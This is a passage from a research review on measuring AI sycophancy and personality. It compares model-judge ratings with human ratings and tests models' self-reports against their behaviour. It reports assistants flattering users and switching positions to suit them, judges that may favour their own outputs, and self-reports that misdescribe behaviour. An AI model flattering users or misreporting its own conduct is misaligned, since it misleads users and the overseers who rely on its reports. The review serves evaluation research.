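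Gemini 3 Flash's validation labels were within 25 percentage points of the human rate in every set of questions. Its indirectness labels did well on some sets, but on GPT-5 Mini's first replies its rate was 20 to 56 points below the human rate. Claude 3 Haiku labelled Gemini 3 Flash's replies to the follow-up "Are you sure?" as too indirect at a rate 72 to 85 points higher than people did. Gemini 3 Flash's labels for its own replies were within about 6 points of the human rate, so the two judges differed by around 75 points when given the same text and the same yes-or-no question.

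The researchers responded by using Gemini 3 Flash to judge validation and indirectness and Claude 3 Haiku to judge framing. This is sensible, but they chose each judge because it fitted their sample of human labels, so it will probably do somewhat worse on new answers. Their measure, the difference in rates, can also hide disagreement. If people and a judge each call half the answers indirect, the difference is zero even if they pick opposite halves.

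The contrast between position and manner is still confounded by differences in the human labels. The people who labelled positions were mostly experts or the researchers themselves, who had worked through the definitions, whereas research assistants rated flattery. It is also easier for a judge to match the majority view of three people than one person's rating. And no judge can match every rater when the raters disagree, as they often did in *The Granularity Gap*.

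### How a judge can agree with people and still be biased

Matching human agreement sounds like a demanding test, but it is an easy one when the raters are unreliable. Spearman's correction can remove the effect of the raters' noise. A judge that always gives an answer the same score has a reliability of 1, so its correlation with the average opinion of very many raters is:

correlation with general opinion = judge–human correlation ÷ √(human–human correlation)

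For flattery in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, this gives .45 ÷ √.22, or about .96. The judge's ratings captured nearly everything the assistants' ratings had in common, which is a much better result than the .45 suggests. For agreement with the user, it gives .30 ÷ √.42, or only about .46. Both estimates are rough, because with 160 conversations the human correlation of .22 could plausibly be anywhere from .07 to .36. But they show that judge–human correlations of similar size can mean very different things.

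A model judge can agree with people as well as they agree with each other, yet base its scores mostly on something other than flattery. Suppose that two people's ratings of flattery correlate at .25, and so do a judge's and a person's. By the formula, the judge's correlation with general opinion is .50, so general opinion accounts for only a quarter of the variation in its scores. Suppose that another 64% comes from a bias toward fluent, structured answers that is unrelated to flattery, and that judges from other developers have the same bias. Any two of these judges' scores will correlate at .89.

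The number of judges matters much less than whether they make different mistakes. Averaging three model judges that agree at .89 raises the correlation with general opinion only from .50 to .52, and no number of such judges could raise it past .53. Four people would reach .76, because their errors are unrelated and largely cancel. High agreement among model judges can therefore mislead a researcher into trusting their scores.

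Correlations also don't show whether a judge's scores are consistently higher or lower than people's. On the nine-point scale for agreement with the user, people gave the default chatbots in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* an average of 5.8 and the judge gave them 7.5. For flattery, the averages were 5.4 and 6.3. All four averages are above the midpoint of 5, so people and the judge both rated the chatbots as agreeable and flattering. But the judge's average for agreement was 2.5 points above the midpoint, compared with 0.8 for people.

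The judge also recorded a smaller increase in agreement than the human raters did when the researchers made the chatbots more sycophantic. Its ratings rose by 0.68 points and the human ratings by 1.16, perhaps because the judge's ratings started closer to the top of the scale. The increases in flattery were nearly the same, at 0.63 for the judge and 0.69 for the human raters.

### 838 conversations rated on the Social Sycophancy Scale

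In their fourth study, Rehani and colleagues tested judges on a larger scale. They used all 838 conversations with flattering and challenging chatbots from which they had drawn the material for their second and third studies. Three model judges each rated every conversation once on the eight items, and the prompt did not reveal that the text came from an AI. The paper lists the judges as GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the methods section and in one part of the discussion, but as GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.5 elsewhere in the discussion, so it isn't certain which models did the rating.

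All three separated the two kinds of chatbot almost completely. The table shows the difference between the chatbots' average ratings, in points on the five-point scale. The last row gives d for the whole scale.

| | People, second study | People, third study | GPT-4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical Agreement | 1.76 | 1.19 | 2.55 | 2.45 | 2.24 |
| Obsequiousness | 1.65 | 1.27 | 2.09 | 2.45 | 1.97 |
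| Excitement | 0.42 | 0.40 | 2.16 | 2.21 | 1.85 |
| Whole scale | 1.39 | 1.02 | 2.29 | 2.39 | 2.04 |
| Whole scale, d | 2.32 | 1.57 | 4.47 | 4.77 | 5.09 |

Measured by d, the judges appear two to three times as sensitive as people, but d is the difference in points divided by the spread of ratings, so a small spread can make it large. Gemini had the highest d of the three judges but the smallest difference in points. Its ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.40, compared with 0.50 for the other judges and 0.60 to 0.65 for people.

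The comparison is also unfair to people because the spread in their ratings includes differences between hundreds of raters, some stricter than others, while each judge is a single rater. Averaging the ratings from the 18 or so people who read each conversation would remove most of those differences. If a quarter of the variation in the second study came from the conversations and the rest from the raters, d for the averaged ratings would be about 4.3, close to the judges' values. A panel of people may therefore distinguish the two kinds of chatbot nearly as well as these judges did.

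A smaller spread doesn't explain why the judges' ratings show wider gaps in points between the two kinds of chatbot. The judges' gaps for Uncritical Agreement and Obsequiousness are 1.2 to 2.1 times the human ones, as one might expect from raters who use more of the scale, but their gaps for Excitement are 4.4 to 5.5 times the human one. People thought the chatbots differed much less in enthusiasm than in flattery, while the judges' ratings differed about equally in both.

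A halo effect would produce this pattern. If a judge's scores all follow one overall impression of sycophancy, a flattering chatbot will get high marks for enthusiasm even if it wasn't enthusiastic. The café answer flatters its user in calm, even sentences with no exclamation marks. A careful rater would score it high on flattery and low on enthusiasm, while a judge with a strong halo effect would score it high on both.

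The ratings of the challenging chatbot also fit this explanation. People gave it 3.5 and 3.6 for Excitement, above the neutral point of 3, presumably because someone who questions your reasoning can be very interested in the conversation. The judges gave it between 2.3 and 3.0. The instructions may have contributed to these lower scores, since the paper says each judge had to rate the chatbot's "sycophancy on each item". If the prompt used that word, the judges may have treated enthusiasm as a sign of sycophancy.

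Two other explanations are possible. The flattering chatbots may really have written much more excitedly, and people may not have noticed because they each read only one conversation and had nothing to compare it with. Or the conversations that people read may have been unusual, since they rated only about 32 of the 838, sixteen in each of two studies. This is not very likely, because the two studies used different conversations and still found nearly identical gaps of 0.42 and 0.40. Rehani and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could check the second explanation by comparing the judges' and people's ratings of the same 32 conversations.

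To test for the halo effect itself, researchers need conversations in which the facets don't all occur together, such as those with a chatbot that flatters calmly or one that disagrees enthusiastically. Rehani and colleagues suggest building such chatbots to find out which facets make people perceive sycophancy, and the same conversations would show whether a judge can score each facet separately. Asking about one item per prompt might also help, because the judge could not then adjust later scores to match earlier ones.

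Rehani and colleagues' results support the claim that model judges can distinguish a chatbot told to flatter from one told to challenge. This is narrower than their conclusion that automated raters can do what human raters do. By the formula given earlier for d, the chatbot's instructions account for 83 to 87% of the variation in the judges' total scores, which leaves little to distinguish one flattering conversation from another. GPT-4 gave the flattering chatbots an average of 4.91 out of 5, so it could hardly have scored an even more flattering one higher. The study did not test whether different judges would agree on the much smaller differences between commercial assistants.

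### Repeated ratings and self-preference

Judges had a harder task with Yu and Rau's five levels of validation. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 and Doubao Seed 1.8 rated answers to people in personal or workplace conflicts. About a thousand people had already rated the same answers on the same six items. The judges did not know which level an answer was meant to represent, and each rated every answer 100 times. Their ratings reproduced the order of the five levels, but the scores themselves differed from people's. This supports using judges to decide which of two answers is more sycophantic, but not to decide whether people would find an answer excessively sycophantic.

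Repeating the scoring makes a judge's average score very precise. If its scores for an answer vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 between attempts, the average of 100 attempts has a standard error of 0.05. But that average only estimates how this one judge scores the answer. If the judge scores every warm answer a point too high, averaging 100 attempts won't correct this. A panel of 100 human raters would be far more informative because it contains 100 different opinions.

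Repetition can also make a questionnaire look better than it is. Averaging repeated ratings removes the noise from each item, and answers written at five levels of validation will raise the scores on all six items together. Cronbach's alpha would then be close to 1 even if the judge could not tell the items apart. A very high alpha from a judge may therefore reflect a halo effect rather than a good questionnaire.

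Some of the six items also depend on things a judge cannot observe. For the item "This AI assistant is just telling me what I wanted to hear", a user knows what she wanted to hear, while a judge has to infer it from her message. Another item is about whether the assistant would have agreed even if the user had clearly been in the wrong, which neither a person nor a judge can know from one answer.

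In a further phase, Yu and Rau had ten models answer each of 20 real conflicts five times, for a total of 1,000 answers. Models then rated their own answers and those of other models. This is the right kind of design for measuring self-preference, because a model may rate its own answers as less sycophantic simply because they are. Suppose a judge gives its own answers 3.0 for sycophancy and other models' answers 4.0, while the other judges give the same two groups 3.4 and 3.8. The other judges also find its answers less sycophantic, but by 0.4 points instead of 1.0, so the judge's self-preference is the remaining 0.6 points.

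*Sweet Talkers* claims to have found self-preference in GPT-5 Mini because, as a judge, the model agreed with human labels more closely on its own answers than on Gemini 3 Flash's, especially for indirectness. This is evidence that its accuracy depends on whose answers it reads, but a judge that favoured itself would have labelled its own answers as less sycophantic than people did. Its greater accuracy on its own answers could just as well mean that it recognises its own ways of hedging. Gemini, by contrast, was more accurate on GPT-5 Mini's answers than on its own.

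Yu and Rau gave each judge the full set of answers together, with instructions to score each as if it were the only one. The instructions may help, but the other answers are still in the prompt, so a moderately warm reply could seem restrained after several effusive ones. This could affect the comparison between models. Presenting each answer in a new conversation rules out this effect, but requires repeating the instructions a thousand times.

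### When the assistant or the judge changes

Sycophancy scores matter most to developers when they compare a new version of an assistant with the old one, as OpenAI promised to do after withdrawing its GPT-4o update. A judge's general severity doesn't affect this comparison as long as the judge and its prompt stay the same. If the developer replaces the judge with a newer model between releases, the scores can change even if the assistant doesn't. The two judges in *Sweet Talkers* that disagreed by around 75 points show how large that change could be in an extreme case. The developer can solve this by having the new judge rescore the old assistant's answers.

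New human ratings are still needed when the judge stays the same, because the assistant's style may change in ways the judge handles badly. A developer might train an assistant to flatter less openly, for instance by agreeing with users at length without praising them. A judge that mainly responds to praise would rate the assistant as less sycophantic, while people reading the same conversations might find it as sycophantic as before.

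The human sample does not have to be large, but it should include the answers the decision depends on. For a comparison of two versions, 150 conversations from each, with several people rating every conversation, would be more informative than 300 conversations from the old version alone. Researchers can then check whether the judge's errors have the same size and direction for both versions. If the judge's sycophancy scores are half a point above the human average for the old version and half a point below it for the new one, a reported one-point drop in sycophancy is entirely the judge's error, even if the judge's scores correlate strongly with human ratings within each version.

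## Self-report tested against behaviour

Giving a model a questionnaire takes minutes and needs neither human raters nor a model judge, so self-report would be useful even if it predicted behaviour only roughly. Several groups have tested whether it does and found little connection between how models describe themselves and how they behave. Most of these tests used questionnaires designed for humans, and models' answers to those depend heavily on wording and social desirability. But other experiments have found that models can accurately describe habits they picked up in training.

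### Chatbots with assigned personalities

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM “Self-report”?*, built 500 chatbots from GPT-4o. Each chatbot's prompt described it with five adjectives from the high or low end of one Big Five trait, intensified with "extremely". The prompt also gave it one of five tasks, such as interviewing a job applicant or planning a trip. Each chatbot completed three Big Five questionnaires and carried out its task with one of 500 participants, who then rated its personality on 15 items.

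The table compares chatbots set high on a trait with chatbots set low on it. The gaps are in points on a five-point scale, averaged over the five tasks.

| Trait | Gap in self-report | Gap in users' ratings | Correlation of self-report with users' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 3.37 | 2.42 | .58 |
| Neuroticism | 3.80 | 0.97 | .33 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.68 | 0.60 | .25 |
| Openness | 3.56 | 0.48 | .23 |
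| Extraversion | 3.65 | 0.73 | .20 |

The prompt moved self-reports across most of the scale on every trait, but users saw a large difference only in agreeableness. The questionnaires seem to have recorded mainly what the prompt told the chatbot to be. How well they matched users' ratings then depended on how much the prompt changed the conversation. Users can notice rudeness in any task, but a chatbot acting as an interviewer has to keep asking questions even when it is prompted to be introverted.

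The chatbots' self-reports were most accurate for agreeableness, which is highly evaluative, and least accurate for extraversion. Vazire found a different pattern in people, whose self-ratings were accurate for visible, fairly neutral traits such as talkativeness.

The average correlation in the table is .32, close to the .36 that a meta-analysis cited by Zou and colleagues found between people's self-ratings and others' ratings of them. The chatbots had far more extreme personalities than most people, which should have made agreement easier. But only one user rated each chatbot, on three items per trait, so noise probably lowered the correlations. Self-report was also only weakly related to whether users liked the conversation. Its strongest correlation with their experience was .19, while perceived conscientiousness reached .76 in the travel task. A halo effect probably inflated the .76,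 because the same person gave both ratings.

The agreeableness result is also of limited use for studying sycophancy. If the published overall average covers all 500 chatbots, users rated those with no agreeableness setting about 4.0, compared with 4.1 for those told to be extremely agreeable. Nearly all of the difference would then come from the disagreeable chatbots. Self-report can identify an assistant that a prompt has made rude, but developers need to distinguish between assistants that are all pleasant.

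Huang and Hadfi (2025), in *Beyond Self-Reports*, compared self-report with ratings by other agents. They prompted 100 GPT-4o agents with a level from 1 to 6 on each Big Five trait, then had each agent talk with 15 GPT-4o observers playing its friends, relatives or colleagues. The assigned levels correlated at .93 to .97 with the agents' self-reports and at .55 to .86 with the observers' average ratings, so self-report was the better method for recovering the prompted levels.

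People's ratings of the same dialogues favoured the observers. The observers' ratings were closer to the human ones on all five traits. For agreeableness, they differed from human ratings by an average of 0.47 points, compared with 1.19 for self-report. Ranking the agents gave a less clear result:

| Correlation with human ratings | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
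|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | −.25 | .47 | .79 | .63 | .22 |
| Observers | .48 | .43 | .76 | .85 | .42 |

The human check covered only 16 samples, each rated by two people. With so few samples, a correlation of .43 has a 95% confidence interval from about −.08 to .76, so most of the differences in the table could be due to chance. When Huang and Hadfi repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5 and Llama-3, the observers' rankings of agents were closer to human rankings than the self-report rankings were in nine of ten cases. This makes the observers' advantage more credible, though its size remains uncertain.

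One agent, Ethan, was prompted to have the lowest possible level of agreeableness. When his mentor asked for advice about allocating resources, he suggested sticking with current practice and apologised for not being more help. He rated his own agreeableness 1.7, while observers gave him 3.0 on average. Across all agents, observers' ratings of agreeableness were 0.91 points above self-ratings. Huang and Hadfi suspect that training to please users biases the self-reports. Ethan's results are better explained if training kept his behaviour polite while his self-report followed the prompt.

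### Behavioural tasks, including sycophancy

Prompted characters are a special case because the model can repeat the description in its prompt. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) first tested twelve models in their default state, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models completed questionnaires on the Big Five traits and self-regulation, then tasks adapted from psychology that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy.

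In the sycophancy task, a model answered a moral dilemma with no correct answer, then saw the same dilemma introduced by a user who held the opposite opinion. Han and colleagues counted the model as sycophantic if it switched to the user's side. The task measures whether a model changes its position under social pressure but does not cover praise or validation, so a model that does well on it could still give the café answer.

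About 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with 50% expected by chance. The directions varied by trait, task and model, so the unexpected associations were not consistent enough to be useful either. The association between agreeableness and sycophancy found in people was weak or absent in the models. Qwen3 235B was the only model whose associations matched the human directions clearly more often than chance, at 82%.

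These results are weaker evidence about default traits than they seem. Han and colleagues ran each model 27 times, using three ordinary system prompts, three levels of randomness and three repetitions of each combination, and looked for associations across these runs. A model's character hardly changes between such runs, so there was little real variation for a questionnaire to predict. If each model contributed 27 pairs of scores, a correlation would have to exceed about .38 to be statistically significant, but even in people, broad traits rarely correlate with a specific behaviour at more than .20.

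Their second experiment created more variation by giving the models an agreeable persona, with the prompt written in three ways. It tested how well questionnaire scores and sycophancy each predicted whether the persona was present. A one-standard-deviation increase in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the persona was present by roughly 37 to 81. The same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by 0.95 to 1.4, and at least one of the three results was statistically significant. The persona may therefore have made models slightly more sycophantic with some prompts, but this change was far smaller than the change in self-report. A persona of high self-regulation likewise changed the questionnaire scores but had no significant effect on risk-taking.

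An agreeable persona can affect behaviour. Users in Zou and colleagues' study could easily tell agreeable chatbots from disagreeable ones, but they were judging manner, while the sycophancy task records only the position a model takes. A persona could make a model warmer without making it give in more often. The models may also have been so agreeable by default that the persona made little difference. Either way, higher self-reported agreeableness was a poor predictor of whether a model would change its position to suit a user.

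### Answers to real requests

Card games and moral dilemmas differ from what people usually ask chatbots. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used 104 real requests from chatbot conversations and advice forums, each with five possible answers. Earlier work with 681 people had established which answers go with which personality traits and which values, such as benevolence or power. Song and colleagues calculated how likely each of eight open models was to produce each answer. A model that is likely to give answers tagged as agreeable counts as agreeable in its behaviour, regardless of how it describes itself.

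They then ranked the traits, and separately the values, within each model. Two questionnaires on the same subject produced similar rankings, with average correlations of .74 for values and .77 for traits. The correlations between questionnaires and answer probabilities were only .28 to .31 for values and .11 to .26 for traits. A ranking of five traits is a crude measure, and results for single models ranged from −.80 to .90, but the difference between the two kinds of comparison was statistically significant. It remained after the researchers corrected for answer length, which they needed to do because longer answers are automatically less probable.

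Song and colleagues used the people who had rated the answers to check whether the answers measure the same things as the questionnaires. People's questionnaire scores modestly predicted which answers they found similar to their own thinking. Grouping the answers by value explained 8.4% of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 2.3% expected by chance. In the models, the grouping explained no more than expected by chance, but the same kind of grouping explained 53% of the variation in their scores on the values questionnaire. Models are therefore far more consistent on questionnaires than in their answers, although some of that difference arises because the answers are a noisy measure for people too.

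Song and colleagues trace the consistency to the wording of the items. Models could usually identify which trait or value a questionnaire item measured ("has a forgiving nature" plainly concerns agreeableness), but they could hardly ever do so for the realistic answers. When the researchers disguised the items, for example by changing "is talkative" to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say", the share of variation explained by the trait fell from 49% to 24%, and agreement between the questionnaires and the answer probabilities rose. The effect was weaker for the values items, where it could be due to chance.

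Training models to follow instructions affected the two measures differently. On the questionnaires, the trained models scored higher for socially valued traits than the untrained versions in 11 of 12 comparisons. The corresponding answers became more likely in seven and less likely in five. A developer who relied on the questionnaires would have concluded that the training made the models kinder in almost every case.

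### What models can report about themselves

The evidence in favour of self-report comes from a different kind of experiment. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a habit, such as taking risky economic decisions, without describing the habit. The models could sometimes describe it when asked. Unlike Zou and colleagues' chatbots, they had no description in the prompt to copy.

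An earlier paper, *Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2024), tested whether a model knows anything about itself that an observer could not learn. The researchers trained one model to predict its own answers to hypothetical prompts, and a second model to predict the first model's answers from examples. The first model predicted its own answers better than the second did. Self-prediction worked for simple properties of an answer but not for more complex tasks, and it needed training that a model filling in a questionnaire has not had.

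Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, cite newer work on introspection with similar results. Trained models can report how much weight they give to different considerations in a decision, and some of the most capable models can detect a concept that researchers have inserted into their internal activity. But a model with access to some internal information may not use it when asked for a number, so Martorell and Bianchi test whether it does.

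The researchers studied eight open models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. In each model, they found patterns of internal activity that distinguish, for example, text written in a happy voice from text written in a sad one. They measured the strength of such patterns for happiness, interest, focus and impulsiveness throughout 100 ten-turn conversations. At every turn, they also asked the model to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was, from 0 to 9, then removed the question and answer from the conversation before continuing.

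The ratings had little to do with the model's state before the question. Even where the two were clearly related, the pattern measured before the question explained only 2.0% of the variation in ratings on average, compared with 13.6% when measured just as the model began to answer. By then, the question had shifted the pattern by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, but a question about the length of the last answer shifted it just as much.

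Artificially strengthening a pattern usually moved the rating in the expected direction, so the ratings were not arbitrary, but they were not specific. A rating was most closely related to the pattern for its own state in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state, and a model's rating of itself tracked its rating of the user almost as closely as its rating of "the assistant". Larger models' ratings distinguished more clearly between the model and the user, but they did not track the state before the question any better and were no more specific to the state being rated. Even the largest model in the study is much smaller than leading commercial ones.

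Martorell and Bianchi's results concern passing states, while sycophancy and verbosity are habits. A model with no stable mood to report may still consistently tend to write long answers. Martorell and Bianchi also acknowledge that the measurement taken after the question may partly reflect the number the model is about to write. Their warning about method still applies to habits, because a question changes the state of the model that answers it. Even a number that reflects something inside the model may therefore reflect an effect of being asked.

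### Broad traits and specific habits

Betley and colleagues asked about one trained habit, whereas agreeableness covers many tendencies, from forgiveness to politeness. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested how much this difference in breadth matters. They gave 11 models both Big Five items and items about the exact behaviour in the task that followed, such as "I intend to flip cards carefully" for a card game. In people, stated intentions of this kind correlate with behaviour at about .47, much more strongly than broad traits do.

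The models sometimes did the task in the same conversation as the questionnaire and sometimes in a separate one. The table gives the average correlation between the specific items and behaviour across different settings of the same model. The last column gives the correlation between a model's behaviour in the two arrangements under matching settings.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of the behaviour |
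|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

The best Big Five traits reached only .06 to .07 on the first three tasks, even in the same conversation. Specific items did clearly better. For sycophancy, they predicted behaviour as well as intentions do in people, but the correlation disappeared when the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations. The models' answers to the sycophancy items stayed fairly consistent between the two arrangements, at .59, but their sycophantic behaviour did not, so the questionnaire had apparently influenced the behaviour it was meant to predict. Users don't give an assistant a questionnaire first, so a developer who wants to know how it treats them needs the figure from separate conversations.

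In the implicit-bias study, when a model stated a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes, it tended to produce more of them. Kocielnik and colleagues expected this, because people who try hard to suppress bias can show the same reversal. The models' answers therefore predicted their behaviour without describing it accurately, and anyone who took those answers at face value would have expected a stronger intention to mean fewer stereotypes.

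A habit probably has to be both stable and specific before a model can report it. Training on many examples of risky choices produces a habit that appears in every new conversation. Sycophancy in these tests depended heavily on what was already in the conversation, so there was little for a self-report to describe. The implicit-bias task shows that stability alone doesn't guarantee an accurate report. Only two of the eleven models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept clearly positive correlations between self-report and behaviour across separate conversations, averaged over the tasks.

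### Changes in one model and differences between models

Studies of trained habits compare a model with itself before and after training, or with a version trained the opposite way. Self-report can succeed at that and still rank different models wrongly. Suppose two models rate their own verbosity from 1 to 5, and a developer then trains both to be brief:

| | Self-rating before | Words per answer before | Self-rating after | Words per answer after |
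|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 200 | 3 | 100 |
| Model B | 3 | 400 | 2 | 200 |

Both models report the change correctly. But Model A always gives itself a higher rating for wordiness than Model B gives itself, although Model B writes twice as much. The two models use the scale differently, as Meyer and colleagues found real models do. This bias cancels out only when a model is compared with itself.

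This explains only part of the conflict, because a persona prompt also changes one model, and there self-report moved a long way while behaviour hardly did. The result depends on how the model is changed. Training on examples changes behaviour directly, and the self-description may follow, whereas a persona prompt supplies a self-description that the behaviour may not match. Kocielnik and colleagues found the same thing with 30 detailed characters, which made the models' self-reports more consistent between conversations, but the correlation with sycophancy in separate conversations was still only .09.

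None of these experiments tested whether models that report less sycophancy than others are less sycophantic. Han et al. and Kocielnik et al. looked for associations within each model, and Song et al. ranked traits within each model. Contreras came closest to that test by comparing 25 models using items written for models, and also found a gap between self-report and behaviour on every factor except Verbosity.

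### Concrete questions and rating scales

A third possible explanation is format, since questionnaires use rating scales while Binder and colleagues asked about particular answers. Researchers can check a model's reply to a concrete question, such as whether it would recommend a contract to the café user, by sending it her message in a new conversation.

What an item asks about seems to matter more than how the model has to answer it, so the rating scale is probably not the main problem. Kocielnik and colleagues used rating scales for both kinds of item, and the specific items still did far better than the Big Five. Song and colleagues also kept the scale when they replaced trait words with descriptions of behaviour, and agreement with the models' answers improved. Martorell and Bianchi asked a short, direct question, but the ratings they got barely tracked the state they were asking about.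 This conclusion is tentative because no experiment here changed only the format.

In a direct test, researchers would train several versions of each of several models to flatter users to different degrees, without describing flattery in the training data. They would then give every version broad items, specific items and concrete questions in fresh conversations, and have people rate its answers to ordinary requests. If self-reports rose with flattery within each model, developers could use them to check whether a new version had become more sycophantic, a change that OpenAI's tests missed in April 2025. If self-reports also ranked different models correctly, they could help people choose between assistants. The existing evidence gives some reason to hope for the first result and very little for the second.

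## Responsiveness: self-report is closer to model judges than to people

Contreras compared the 25 models' descriptions of themselves with ratings of what they wrote in response to 20 requests. People rated 300 of the 2,500 answers, while three model judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, covered the full set. On Responsiveness, the judges' ratings matched the models' self-reports much better than people's ratings did. If self-report and model judges share a bias, checking one against the other will make both look more accurate than they are.

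### Which traits the judges could score

Each judge rated the same five statements as the human raters, one per trait. No judge scored models from its own developer, which rules out the simplest form of self-preference but not a preference that models from different developers share.

| Trait | Among judges, single answers (ICC) | People and judges, single answers (ICC) | People and judges, model averages on the same 300 answers (r) | People and judges, model averages on all available answers (r) |
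|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | .82 | .51 | .78 | .63 |
| Verbosity | .61 | .45 | .53 | .53 |
| Responsiveness | .49 | .42 | .62 | .59 |
| Boldness | .43 | .16 | .57 | .55 |
| Deference | .31 | .12 | .38 | .25 |

The figures for agreement among judges measure the reliability of a single judge. Combining three judges raises reliability to about .74 for Responsiveness and .57 for Deference. Before collecting the data, Contreras set an average correlation of .65 between judges as the minimum for relying on them without human ratings. Responsiveness, Boldness and Deference all fell short. With all available answers, people's and judges' average ratings of the 25 models correlated at .51 across the five traits (95% confidence interval .28 to .66).

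People and model judges agree less on single answers than on model averages, largely because human ratings of single answers are noisy. About three people rated each answer, and their average rating for Responsiveness had a reliability of only .18. Even a perfect judge would be expected to correlate with that average at no more than .42 (the square root of .18), which is the correlation these judges reached. Model averages combine a median of 37 human ratings, which raises the reliability for Responsiveness to .47.

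Noise explains much less of the disagreement about Deference and Boldness. The limits are about .45 and .50, while the observed figures are .12 and .16. On Boldness, people and judges disagreed about which answers were original but largely agreed about which models were. Perhaps judges rate any story as more original than any piece of practical advice, while people compare each answer with what is usual for that request. This difference would mostly cancel out when each model's scores are averaged over many requests.

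The two sets of model averages differ because they use different answers. In the 300-answer set, people and judges read the same texts. If one model happened to have several answers to risky requests in the set, both would rate it as guarded, and their agreement would rise even if the model was not usually guarded. Contreras also chose the 300 to include answers the judges scored low, middling and high, and a wider spread raises correlations. In the other comparison, the judges' averages cover 100 answers per model and people's only 7 to 19, so chance differences between the answers lower agreement. This comparison is the better guide to whether judges can rank models, though its figures are probably somewhat too low.

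Correcting those figures for noise in the human averages gives about .95 for Verbosity, .86 for Responsiveness, .80 for Guardedness, .78 for Boldness and .45 for Deference. With 25 models, these estimates are too rough to rank the first four traits. Deference is the only trait for which the study gives no good evidence that judges could replace people.

### Observable traits and evaluative traits

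Judges agreed most about Guardedness and Verbosity, which Contreras attributes to how directly these traits show in the text. But these two traits are also less evaluative than Responsiveness, and a halo effect may distort scores more for evaluative traits. With only five traits, the study can't fully separate the two explanations.

The results fit observability somewhat better than evaluativeness. Responsiveness is the most clearly evaluative of the five, yet people and judges agreed about it almost as well as about Guardedness. Deference is less clearly good or bad, since some users want an assistant that keeps to its instructions, but it came last on every measure.

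The choice of requests may matter as much as either property. Contreras wrote only four of the 20 requests to bring out each trait. Judges can agree that an answer to "when did the roman empire fall?" isn't guarded, because it plainly doesn't hold anything back. They would find it much harder to say whether the answer deferred to the user, who offered no view to defer to. In Funder's terms, the models seldom did anything relevant to Deference. For Guardedness, the average correlation between judges also drops from .83 to .67 when Contreras uses ranks instead of scores, so a few extreme answers account for some of the high agreement.

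A better test would include a visible, evaluative trait, such as rudeness, and a neutral trait that is hard to see in a single answer, such as how much an assistant varies its examples between users. It would also need enough requests where the models could show each trait.

### Testing for a single shared factor

Self-reported Responsiveness correlates at .53 with the judges' averages and at .18 with people's, while people and judges correlate at .59. Contreras asked whether one underlying trait could produce all three figures. Suppose it does, and that the errors in the three measures are unrelated. Let *s*, *p* and *j* be the correlations of self-report, people's ratings and judges' ratings with that trait, none of them negative. Then:

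self-report with judges = *s* × *j*

people with judges = *p* × *j*

self-report with people = *s* × *p*

Multiplying the first two gives *s* × *p* × *j*². Since *j*² cannot be more than 1, the correlation between self-report and people must be at least as large as that product. The product is about .32 (.31 from the rounded figures), but the observed correlation is .18, which would require *j*² to be about 1.7.

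Noise in the human ratings can't explain the shortfall, because it lowers *p*, which reduces the product and the correlation between self-report and people in the same proportion. Chance can explain it. A correlation of .18 across 25 models has a 95% confidence interval from about −.23 to .54, and the other two correlations are also uncertain. When Contreras resampled the models, the interval for the difference ran from .36 below the minimum to .07 above it, so a single factor remains possible. If the true shortfall is .14, a study would need roughly 120 models for an 80% chance of detecting it.

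An earlier version of the paper ruled out a single factor, but it contained a scoring error. Contreras averaged the items without reversing those that ran in the opposite direction, which included 11 of the 29 Responsiveness items. Correcting the error raised the correlation between self-report and human ratings from .04 to .18, while the correlation between self-report and model judges' ratings stayed at .53.

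Another test, of whether .53 is significantly larger than .18, gives p = .04. Contreras added it after the original analysis and did not correct it for the number of traits. Even if there were no real differences, five independent tests would produce at least one p-value that low about 19% of the time.

A significant difference also wouldn't prove that self-report and judges share a bias. The judges' averages are steadier than people's, so self-report should correlate more strongly with judges even if all three measure the same trait. For example, if *s* is .55, *j* is .97 and *p* is .60, self-report will correlate at .53 with judges and .33 with people. The p-value is a reason to repeat the study with more models and more human ratings, but it is weak evidence about the cause.

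### What could link self-report to the judges

The link between self-report and judges is less likely to be due to chance than the difference between people and judges. A correlation of .53 across 25 unrelated models would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, or about 3% of the time if it is the largest of five correlations. Models from the same developer resemble each other, so these percentages are too low, but the correlation stays between .47 and .59 when Contreras leaves out any one developer's models.

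Length and formatting don't explain the link between self-report and model judges either. When Contreras removed the effects of average word count, markdown formatting (such as headings, bullets and bold type) and exclamation marks, the correlation between the two rose from .53 to .67. The correlation between self-report and people also rose, to .30, which is .09 below the new single-factor minimum of .39. The gap was .14 without the controls, so the evidence that people see something different is weaker with them. The controls also leave out anything a simple program can't count, such as whether an answer sounds attentive.

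Contreras suggests that models may learn a shared standard of good assistance in training. A model that had learned this standard well would describe itself in those terms and write answers that met it. Model judges with similar training would score those answers highly, but people might not. For example, a judge might count an answer to the café user as specific because it opens by mentioning her friendship, savings and sister, while a person might notice that the rest of the advice would suit anyone.

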